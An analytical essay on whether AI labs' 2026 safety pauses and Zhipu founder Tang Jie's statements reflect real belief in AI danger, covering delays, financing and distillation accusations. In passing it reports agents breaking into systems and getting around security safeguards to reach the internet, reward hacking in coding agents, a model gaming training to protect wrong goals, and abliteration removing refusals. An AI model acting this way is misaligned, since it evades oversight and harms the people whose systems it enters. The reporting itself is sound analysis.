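Amodei's November essay proposed legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done to slow itself down. The most widely reported step was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

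Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group's model implied that the 42-day delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime.

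The estimate concerns how much safety the delay adds, but a costly signal depends on how much the sender gives up, and the two can differ. If the new model would add 10 percent to Anthropic's sales and reached customers six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $780 million in revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, no matter how few days the delay gained for the world.

But Anthropic may have lost much less. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspected "safety-washing". Perhaps the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would have kept the chips busy during the pause. Jacob Young replied that if the public statement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. That seems right about an outright lie, but it is less reassuring if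 the pause was real and came at a convenient moment.

A commercial firm would also want to protect its weights, because they are expensive to produce, but it would more likely do the security work without delaying training. The delay is therefore modest evidence of sincerity. It would be stronger evidence if METR or another evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to start training in November.

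Anthropic also held back finished models, which is usually harder on a company. Most of the money needed to build a finished model has already been spent, and customers can try a competitor's while they wait. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This had pushed back some launches. The pause was separate from the training delay, though Johnson's article runs the two together.

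Even so, a firm that cared only about money might have done the same, because a major cyberattack carried out using Claude could bring lawsuits and another export-control order like the one in June. Misuse filters also target people who abuse a model, while Amodei's September warning was mainly about models acting on their own.

The least publicised measure fits that warning better. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company's engineers work more slowly when they can't use the newest model. Customers don't see the restriction, and it brought no publicity until Amodei mentioned it. It is hard to think of a good commercial reason for it other than fear that the model would damage the company's own systems,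 which is part of what Amodei was warning about. He did not say how long the restriction lasted, so the loss of engineering time could have been anything from trivial to serious.

Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If the new model made research 1.25 times as fast, each wait would set the company back by about three days. Repeating the wait with every new model increases the delay, because each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that a lab that did this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

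The wait that attracted less attention would show more clearly than the six-week training delay that Anthropic believes its warnings, but only if the company continues it for years. Anthropic has called the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. For now, the wait costs so little that good publicity might make up for it, and a purely commercial lab could have made the same offer.

### Contracts, a launch and a dropped promise

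The *Global Times* relied mainly on Anthropic's computing contracts, which total at least $180 billion, excluding the monthly payments to SpaceX. The newspaper reasonably asked why a company that wanted to slow down would buy so much computing power.

Some of that computing power will serve customers of existing models, and alignment research needs chips too. Amodei had also said that pacing does not mean halting training. The contracts are therefore compatible with believing in the danger, but they fit less well with expecting a long slowdown. Anthropic has to pay whether or not it has new models to sell, which makes each extra month of restraint more expensive. A purely commercial firm with Anthropic's growth would have signed much the same deals.

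The *Global Times* also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work while Amodei urged the industry to do so. That was close to the truth in September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity evaluations, but it did so after its own agents misbehaved, and the pauses ended before the essay appeared. On September 22, ten days after the essay, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic was still preparing new models for release. The newspaper's description was out of date by the end of November, at least for pretraining and general release.

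On February 24 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, with a substantially different version. This counts more heavily against the company than anything on the *Global Times* list. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The level of risk depends on what all the frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

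People disagree about whether that argument is sincere or self-serving, and Dearnaley's arithmetic shows how it could be both. But a promise to pause matters most when it has become hard to keep, and Anthropic loosened this one as its models were approaching the levels the policy was written for. That is a reason to give less weight to Amodei's assurance in November that the company "would stop" if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. It is also a reason to give less weight to his statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead, until someone outside the company can put figures on it.

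The training delay nine months later looks rather like what the old policy had required. Anthropic decided that its security and alignment were below the standard it wanted for the next generation of models, so it held off training them. This time Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay.

Some people who take the danger very seriously also think Anthropic is doing far too little. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree about strategy, but they could still share the same fear.

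### OpenAI and xAI

By September, OpenAI had stopped more training than Anthropic had, but it was under more pressure. Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face intrusion. ABC News reported the same day, in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), that the pause covered some of OpenAI's training.

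A second pause followed in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites over the summer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Lotz says the immediate cause was an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

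Two pauses within six weeks must have slowed OpenAI's work, and they show that it took the incidents seriously. But almost any company would pause after its product had broken into other firms' systems, if only because its lawyers would insist. A delay without an incident would be stronger evidence that OpenAI believes in the larger danger.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, between the two pauses, and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". This is the clearest case of a lab doing what a purely commercial firm would do in the same weeks that its chief executive was talking about slowing down. However, a company that pauses training can still sell a finished model, and the launch came before Altman endorsed Amodei's essay.

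Demand for Astra also made a training slowdown cheaper. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with competitors at a staff meeting. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It could have recovered part of the cost of a pause by using its training chips to serve paying customers.

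There is little evidence about xAI beyond Musk's three-word endorsement of Amodei's essay, which did not commit the company to anything. Musk's companies have conflicting interests in whether competitors slow down. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and would lose some of that income if Anthropic cut back sharply, while xAI would have more time to catch up with any competitor that slowed down.

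## What is Tang Jie's view of safety before AGI?

If it is fair to judge the American labs by their conduct, it is fair to judge critics such as Tang Jie the same way. He builds large models, so he has more conduct to examine than the analysts and columnists. He is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, which researchers from the university started in 2019. According to CAISI (2026), the US government centre that evaluates AI models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, though it was less capable than the leading American models. In January, two days after Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, Tang gave a keynote at an AGI summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua co-hosted (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

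### A remark without an original

Tang is counted among the critics largely because of a remark attributed to him, that discussing safety before AGI exists is low-level. The remark circulates without the original Chinese, a date or an occasion. He may well have said something like it, but readers can't tell what he was responding to or which word he used for "low-level".

The Chinese word behind "low-level" matters because Tang's vocabulary changes a good deal in translation. In July he named 极致安全治理 as one of his company's priorities. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) translates this as "extreme safety governance", while The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* has "ultimate security governance". *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, a blog post about Zhipu by Inferential Gap (2026), has "safety governance to the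 highest standard". "Low-level" is even more ambiguous. It could stand for 低级, which is close to "crude", or 初级, which only means "elementary". It could even stand for 底层, "underlying", which Tang uses for the principles he wants at the base of a model, and in that case he would be calling safety fundamental.

His longer statements are better evidence of what he thinks, and the fullest is a letter he wrote two months before Amodei's essay.

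### The Giant Wave

Tang addressed his letter *巨浪已来* (Tang Jie, 2026), or "The Giant Wave Has Arrived", to Zhipu's staff and to outsiders who care about the future of AI. In it he announced the "Touch High" (摸高) plan, under which the company would spend two years on AGI research instead of chasing quick commercial returns. The letter is dated July 11, two days after a large share sale, so Tang was also telling investors where their money would go, as 字母榜 (2026) pointed out in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*. That article's title calls Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic.

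The plan has four parts:

- *Long tasks.* Zhipu wants a model that can take a goal such as designing a new cancer drug, break it into thousands of smaller jobs, and remember what it has learned along the way.
- *Autonomous agent systems.* Thousands of agents with different skills would debate, review each other's code and allocate resources without a person directing them.
- *Full self-training.* Models would produce their own training data, partly by competing against each other, and would rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox. Tang wants the pace of improvement to escape "the physical limits of human engineers".
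- *Safety governance.* Tang calls this the part he most wants to stress.

Tang wrote that safety constraints must tighten as capabilities grow. He wanted human ethics, social norms and Chinese law written into the model's "value function" as basic axioms, and rejected safety patches added from outside. He also promised resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.5 billion), for interpretability research.

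That is about fourteen times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million. If the company spends it, few organisations will have put more into the subject. But Tang did not say when the company would spend it, and "resources" can include computing power shared with other projects.

The idea of axioms is less convincing, because developers can't type a rule into a language model and have it hold the way an axiom holds in geometry. They train the model on examples and rewards that make some behaviour more likely, then test whether it learned what they intended. Tang also wrote that AI must serve both human welfare and national strategy, but he did not explain what a model should do when the two conflict.

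In his July letter, Tang treated American announcements about AI risk as a reason for concern, though other Chinese writers had been calling such announcements a sales pitch since early June. He argued that his sense of urgency was not groundless because the American companies behind the most advanced foreign models had delayed public releases over the risks, and the heads of those companies were warning that AI would reshape the global balance of power. He concluded that work on superintelligence and on "superalignment" (alignment for AI much smarter than people) must advance together.

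### Too early, or too shallow?

If Tang Jie did make the remark, he could have meant that current systems are too weak for the serious problems to appear, so safety work now is premature. He could also have meant that today's safety work is shallow compared with what AGI will require.

The view that safety work can be premature is reasonable. Amodei held a version of it about the models of 2023, though not about current ones. Someone in Beijing who still held it would disagree with him mainly about when safety work stops being premature.

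Tang's writing, however, suggests that he doesn't consider current models weak. He told his staff that AI training AI had already taken shape and that frontier models were beginning to judge their own work. In June, when someone online asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Fable, Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027 and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to a headline on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

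"Before AGI" as Tang uses it also includes very capable systems. He defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, and the only test he accepts is whether it can produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. A system could do most office work, run a company without employees and train its own successor, all of which Tang plans to build before AGI, and still fail that test. The swarm that Amodei feared in September would not need to pass it either. If Tang thought safety could wait for AGI as he defines it, he would be postponing it past most of the dangers people were arguing about.

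The complaint that current work is shallow fits him much better. He dislikes bolted-on patches, and filters outside a model are a large part of how companies now keep it from doing harm. In 2025 he co-wrote a position paper, *The superalignment of superhuman intelligence with large language models*, that proposed a framework for the harder problem of aligning superhuman intelligence. In May 2026 he posted that as the technical wave hits, "we must also start thinking seriously about how to regulate it", which suggests he thought the serious thinking had yet to begin.

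Tang's reported statements before and after September both express concern about safety. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua governance scholar, wrote in *Foreign Policy* shortly before the dispute that Tang and Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, had both recently stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao works at Tang's university and was arguing for talks between Washington and Beijing, so she had some reason to find agreement. But Li (2026) reported on November 2, in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. If he had thought in September that it was too early to work on safety, he would have had to change his mind twice in four months.

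Tang is still not cautious about building AI. Three of the four parts of his plan would make AI more capable, and full self-training is close to the recursive self-improvement that worried Amodei. He ends the letter by warning that anything short of the summit is failure. Tang seems to take the danger seriously but to think the answer is to develop AI faster, with better safeguards. Anthropic held roughly the same view until its leaders began to doubt it.

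### Safety through openness

Tang differs from Anthropic most clearly over who should have the models. He wrote that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising in the open, not from closing technology off. He thinks frontier AI should not belong to a few people or be taken back at any moment under a handful of rules. He was probably thinking of the American order that had cut users off from two Anthropic models a month earlier. He may also have been addressing Chinese readers, because Beijing was then weighing curbs on China's best open models, as The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* noted.

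This view has some merit. Inferential Gap reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response. A defender who can run a capable model on its own machines doesn't need a supplier's permission in an emergency. Open weights also let independent researchers look for faults, whereas METR could see inside Anthropic only by invitation and published only what Anthropic had not redacted.

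The argument relies on a comparison with open-source software, though, and the comparison fails when a flaw needs fixing. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix and responsible users install it. A flaw in an open-weight model stays in every copy that people have already downloaded, and anyone who likes the flaw can keep it. Openness helps people discover that a model is dangerous, but it also means the model can't be withdrawn once they know. How much that matters depends on the danger. The extra scrutiny is clearly worth it for a model that writes bad code, but less clearly for one that can break into computer systems at scale, because attackers may need only one copy.

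### What Zhipu did with GLM-5.3

On August 14, a month after the letter, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns.

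Zhipu published more about this release than it had to. It gave the model's scores on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming vulnerabilities, where GLM-5.3 came top. It said the model had found nearly 2,500 real flaws, and it listed in a public ledger whether it had disclosed each one. It also started OpenVuln, a service that scans open-source projects and helps their maintainers fix the flaws it finds. GLM-5.3 remained well behind Anthropic's Mythos on two tests of exploiting flaws, which is the skill an attacker needs.

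Zhipu used two kinds of safeguards. On its own servers, a separate filter and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning check for harmful hacking. These are patches of the sort Tang had criticised, and people who download the model don't get them. For those users, Zhipu relied on what it calls "deep safety alignment", extra training meant to make the model itself refuse abuse while still helping defenders. Tang's preference for safety built into the model is therefore partly a practical need, since a company that releases its weights can't rely on safeguards that run on its own servers.

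Built-in refusals are not very robust either. Researchers have shown that abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusing, can disable much of this behaviour without retraining and with fairly little computing power. A sensible precaution is for developers to try this on their own models before release. Zhipu, Tang's own company, did not say whether it would. It did concede that once weights are public, "no developer can guarantee control over every downstream modification or use", which is a fair statement of the main objection to Tang's letter.

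Inferential Gap also criticised the fixed date. Thinking Machines, the American company whose chief scientist signed the employees' letter in July, says its release stages need not end in publishing the weights, because each step should depend on what the previous one revealed. Zhipu's schedule left little time for problems to emerge. On August 25, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the weights were still expected that Friday, two weeks after the announcement. Zhipu did release them, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrail with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

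Zhipu gave up little by the delay, since subscribers to its coding products could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. The delay is therefore a weaker costly signal than Anthropic's training delay. It also closely resembles the behaviour that Chinese writers had been mocking, because Zhipu announced that its new model was unusually dangerous, gave figures as proof, and sold access in the meantime. Anyone who counts the Mythos announcement as fear marketing should count this one as well, although Zhipu did give outsiders scores and a ledger to check. The more natural conclusion is that a company whose model is good at hacking will end up saying so, partly out of pride and partly out of caution.

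Zhipu's earlier record is poor. In 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and it later told prospective shareholders that it was the only Chinese AI company to have done so. An independent tracker found that by the February 2025 deadline Zhipu had shown no evidence of carrying out the commitments in any of their five areas. Zhipu doesn't need a Western partner to publish a safety policy, even though the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which makes Western organisations wary of working with it. The measures it announced for GLM-5.3 are a real improvement, but almost all of them address people misusing the model, while Tang's letter was also about controlling systems smarter than people. Inferential Gap suggested watching whether Zhipu hires many interpretability researchers, which would be stronger evidence than another letter.

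### Why waiting is risky

Tang himself cited a Google DeepMind report that gives a good reason not to leave safety until AGI arrives. *From AGI to ASI* describes how superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever got beyond human level. If the number of running AGI systems grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years. They would think far faster than people and freely copy what they learned to each other.

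If the number of systems grows tenfold a year and reaches 100 million after five years, it starts at 1,000. If researchers began serious safety work only when those first 1,000 appeared, and needed three years to find methods that worked, a million systems would be running by then. In Tang's account they would all share the same underlying "brain", so a fault in one would probably be a fault in all of them. The numbers are only a scenario, but even with much slower growth, researchers would have to develop some methods on the weaker systems they have, before the systems that need those methods exist.

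This has a chance of working only because weaker systems, including Zhipu's, show some of the relevant problems. Inferential Gap points to reward hacking in the company's coding agents, which found ways to earn the reward in training without doing the task properly. A person can often spot the trick in a short exercise, but nobody will read every step of the projects lasting weeks or months that Tang wants to automate.

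Tang's plan for full self-training could make such faults harder to correct. A model that understood its own training, but had a slightly wrong idea of what its makers want, could give the answers it expected them to reward so that they had less reason to change it. This could protect the wrong idea from training, which is the main tool its makers have for correcting it. Under Tang's plan, models would also generate more of the training material and people would check less of it.

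Some of the safety work that an AI company needs really is elementary, and Zhipu got it wrong that autumn. In September a blogger, ferstar, discovered that its coding tool, ZCode, had been quietly uploading the whole workspace of anyone logged in, including the full history of their code, to a cloud server. *智谱唐杰，为什么急了？* (元变量, 2026) reports that the archive was encrypted and the key needed to decrypt it existed only in the cloud, so users could not open the copies on their own machines. ZCode had more than two million users and was one of the two products through which Zhipu had first offered GLM-5.3. The company apologised twice and brought in two outside organisations to witness the repairs. This was arguably only a partial success for public scrutiny, since an outsider caught the fault after the data had left people's computers.

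## What does Zhipu's $5 billion raise show?

On September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, Zhipu announced about $5 billion of new financing to help pay for Tang's expensive plan to build models that train their successors. Chinese critics had treated Anthropic's need for investors as a reason to doubt its warnings. By the same reasoning, Zhipu's need for investors would be a reason to doubt its founder if he played down the danger.

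### The shares and the bonds

Zhipu raised about $2 billion through a placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors. It offered 21.97 million shares at HK$714 each, 10 percent below the last close of HK$793, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). The other $3 billion came from convertible bonds that pay no interest and fall due in September 2027.

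A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance, here HK$892.50. That is 25 percent above what the placement investors paid, but they bought at a discount, and 金融界's *50亿美元融资背后，智谱在赌一个怎样的未来？* (2026) points out that the premium over the last market price was only 12.55 percent. The shares closed at HK$740 on September 17, so they needed to rise about 21 percent before conversion was worthwhile.

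An investor who paid 100.5 percent of face value for HK$892,500 of bonds spent about HK$897,000 and can convert them into 1,000 shares. If the shares trade at HK$1,000 when the bonds fall due, the investor converts and makes about HK$103,000. If they trade at HK$740, the investor takes the HK$892,500 back and loses about HK$4,500. The table compares this with buying shares in the placement, ignoring exchange rates and assuming that Zhipu can repay.

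| Share price in September 2027 | Return on shares bought at HK$714 | Return on the bonds |
|---|---|---|
| HK$500 | −30% | −0.5% |
| HK$740 | +4% | −0.5% |
| HK$1,000 | +40% | +11% |
| HK$1,500 | +110% | +67% |

From February 18, 2027, Zhipu can also redeem all the bonds early if its shares trade at about HK$1,160 or more on 20 of 30 trading days. Holders would then normally convert, since the shares would be worth more than the repayment.

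Dina (2026), in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*, calls the bond "less a loan than a ticket". The fullest account of the terms, by 龙, in *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元，主要用于算力基础设施与模型研发*, takes the structure as a sign that the market expects the shares to rise in the long run. That is only partly right, because funds that buy convertible bonds often also bet against the shares, which lets them profit from large swings in either direction. Zhipu's shares had risen from HK$116.20 in January to HK$2,980 in June, then fallen below HK$800, so the right to convert was valuable even to an investor with no opinion about AGI.

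The bonds also give Zhipu a reason to keep investors optimistic for a year. If the shares are below HK$892.50 in September 2027, the bondholders will want about $3 billion in cash. That is nine months before Zhipu expects to have spent the money it raised. It could borrow again to repay them, but probably on worse terms.

### Was the deal done?

Zhipu completed its share sale on September 16 and issued its bonds on September 18, according to a company filing reported in 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). After costs, it received HK$15.66 billion for the shares and $3.01 billion for the bonds. Two earlier reports had described the financing as complete before either date. 钛媒体's *智谱完成50亿美元融资用于扩大算力供给等用途*, published on the evening of September 13, said Zhipu had announced its completion, and TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026)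 followed the next day. Zhipu had signed the placing agreement on September 12, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026), but no payment was due until the deal closed.

The sale was also not a response to Amodei's essay. Reuters reports that Zhipu launched it on Friday, September 11, the day before the essay appeared. The date may have been set by a restriction on share sales. In September Zhipu promised not to sell more shares for 60 days after closing without its placing agents' consent. Its previous share sale had closed on July 13, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a filing under the company's registered English name. September 11 was 60 days later. If the July agreement contained the same promise, Zhipu went back to investors almost as soon as it could.

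### What the money is for

About 60 percent of the proceeds, or $3 billion, will go to the next GLM models, the "fully self-training" system and computing power. Another 15 percent is for expansion and acquisitions, and 25 percent is for working capital and other corporate purposes. The largest share also covers running models for existing customers, so the figures do not show how much Zhipu will spend on self-training. None of the three categories explicitly covers safety or interpretability, to which Tang promised large resources in July, though the research budget could include them.

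Zhipu's announcement described full self-training as a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which the next GLM trains in environments that the previous GLM has built (可, 2026, *智谱约50亿美元融资落定 加码下一代GLM基础模型、完全自训练及算力基建*). Zhipu presented this loop to investors as a reason to buy a day after Amodei had urged great caution about such loops.

Zhipu has models generate data by playing against themselves, and other models check the results before they go into training. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) says that no company can claim to have achieved full self-training, because people still set the goals and limits and often have to step in. The article also lists unsolved problems: a model may overrate its own work, get worse as rounds of self-training accumulate, or slowly drift from the values and goals its makers intended. American safety researchers worry about this last problem, alignment drift,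 which the Chinese business writer raises as an engineering obstacle to an investment plan.

In July, Zhipu had sold 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) for AGI research and expansion, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* reported that the shares were sold at a 13 percent discount and that investors wanted more than were on offer. The September price was 55 percent lower, so Zhipu issued more shares than in July to raise half as much money.

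In *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI*, 陈 (2026) reports that Zhipu had spent all the proceeds of its January listing by the end of August, but still had about HK$20.4 billion of the money it raised in July. *港股大模型双雄大跌，新融资与海外巨头“减速”信号冲击* (2026), an article by 第一财经, calculates that the company had been spending about HK$220 million of the July money a day. At that rate, the rest of the July money and the new money would together last about nine months, until roughly the end of May 2027. Zhipu expects the new money to last until June 2028, so it must think that spending will slow or that sales will pay for more of it.

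Zhipu explained that good computing power was available on favourable terms and takes time to install. 字母榜 adds that leading AI firms raise large sums while money is cheap, in case it becomes scarce, as it could in an AI slowdown.

### What investors made of it

Zhipu's shares fell 9.1 percent on September 14, to HK$721. Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* explains that share prices often fall after such announcements because new shares dilute existing holdings. But the new shares made up 4.5 percent of the enlarged total and sold at a 10 percent discount, which lowers the average value of a share by only about 0.45 percent, a small part of the fall. Investors may also have disliked how soon Zhipu needed more money, or valued the shares closer to the price the placement buyers were paying.

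The American warnings probably contributed to Zhipu's fall. 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reported that chip and AI shares fell worldwide that day, although the research firm Bernstein thought investors need not worry much, since a slowdown is not a pause. MiniMax, another Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong, announced no new financing that weekend but still fell more than 6 percent during the morning, while Zhipu fell more than 10 percent at its lowest. If MiniMax is a fair comparison, more than half of Zhipu's fall had causes other than its own share sale. The comparison is rough because investors may have expected MiniMax to need more money soon too.

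香港商報's *智譜跌破配售價 港股大模型「雙雄」大跌不止* (2026) reported that the shares fell below the placement price of HK$714 on September 15. They then rose 5.9 percent on September 16 and 2.8 percent on September 17, which implies that they closed at about HK$680 on September 15. Investors who had agreed to buy at the placement price were therefore losing money before the sale had closed.

The recovery came as Zhipu raised its forecast. On September 16, management told investors that a lack of computing power was no longer a major limit on short-term growth, and raised the target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* cautions that this measure differs from actual annual revenue. Zhipu multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, so reaching the target would take about $250 million in a single month.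 Annual recurring revenue was $1.6 billion at the end of August, according to 证券时报's *智谱完成50亿美元融资*, so it would have to grow about 17 percent a month to reach the target by the end of December.

Zhipu's actual revenue in the first half of the year was 954 million yuan (about $142 million), nearly five times what it was a year earlier. But the company spent 2.2 times its revenue on research, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 50 percent to 26 percent. Zhipu still depends on investors to pay for its research, and investors had just shown that talk of slowing down worries them.

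### The same test for Zhipu

A company raising money to build self-training models has an interest in calling safety concerns premature. Governments that took loss of control more seriously might restrict such models, and customers or investors might hesitate. Tang also has a personal stake, as Caproasia names him and Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, as the key controlling shareholders. According to 龙, the largest group of shareholders acting together held about 28.6 percent before the sale. That holding was worth roughly $12.6 billion at the September 17 price, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the group more than $1 billion.

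Anthropic had the same kind of interest, because in September it was preparing a far larger share sale. But Zhipu's financing was larger relative to the company's size, at about 11 percent of its market value, compared with about 5 percent for Anthropic's planned sale. A critic who thinks Anthropic's share sale discredits Amodei's warnings should therefore be at least as suspicious of reassurance from Zhipu.

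The interests aren't perfectly opposed, though, because Zhipu might gain time to catch up if only the American labs slowed down. A company in that position would want to praise their caution without imitating it. The fall in Zhipu's shares suggests investors were thinking more about possible harm to the whole industry.

A commercial interest makes a statement less informative. Suppose a lab with nothing to gain would warn of danger 80 percent of the time if it believed in the danger and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. Belief then makes a warning eight times as likely. If warnings help the lab raise money, the figures might be 90 and 60 percent, and belief makes a warning only 1.5 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but a warning is still weak evidence for the danger, not evidence against it, as long as labs that believe in the danger are more likely to warn than labs that don't.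 The same reasoning applies to a founder who plays the danger down.

No known source connects the financing to Tang's remark about safety before AGI, and the remark is undated, so it may have come before or after the sale. It would therefore be unfair to claim that he dismissed safety in order to sell shares. Within days of announcing the better-documented sale in July, Tang published his letter calling for tighter safety constraints, which suggests he did not expect talk of danger to frighten investors.

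Zhipu's case also weakens the theory that AI companies need to frighten people to impress investors, since the prospect of a powerful model can attract money by itself. The company's September announcement presented recursive self-improvement as a route to better models, and Zhipu raised $5 billion without predicting a catastrophe.

But a dangerous capability may have helped Zhipu's sales too. In August, Zhipu had warned about the hacking skill of its model GLM-5.3. By mid-September, orders for CoWork, its service that provides AI agents to companies, had passed 1 billion yuan since the model's launch. Yicai Global reports that cybersecurity was the main use. Buyers were presumably paying for the model's skill rather than the warning, which is also the most natural explanation for Anthropic's success with Mythos.

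## Why is Anthropic in particular distrusted in China?

Chinese AI companies wanted Claude's capabilities, but Anthropic refused to sell to them. OpenAI doesn't serve mainland China either, but Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, wherever they were registered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen games company would lose access even if none of its engineers had ever worked in China. DataFunTalk's *When Claude Leaves China* called the ban a direct blow to companies that relied on Claude for research and development.

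Anthropic cites national security as its reason for restricting access by ownership. Ownership is relevant because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But a customer can't change its owner's nationality, so it could not regain access through good conduct.

The policy also contributed to a researcher's departure. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic after less than a year and named its description of China as an "adversarial nation" as a key reason, according to asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric*. He went to Google DeepMind, another American frontier lab, so he objected to Anthropic rather than to American AI in general.

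### The first accusations of copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. It wrote that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It said the labs bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and could replace any that Anthropic banned.

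A single request usually looked harmless. Anthropic recognised a campaign when coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave the other lab worked solutions for training its own model. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that the lab could use the grades as rewards in training.

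Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, 3.4 million to Moonshot's and 150,000 to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek is the most famous of the three, but its share was less than 1 percent of the total. That is weak evidence that DeepSeek owes its success to Claude, although a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a lot.

Anthropic also argued that people had wrongly taken the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that export controls don't work. It said that much of this progress came from copying American models, and that the copying itself required advanced chips. A Chinese engineer could find this argument maddening, because it leaves little room to credit Chinese engineers for anything they achieve. By this reasoning, the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind, and need to be tighter if they catch up, since they must have done so by copying.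 One could test the argument by stopping the copying and watching whether Chinese models keep improving, and Anthropic may be right that their progress would slow.

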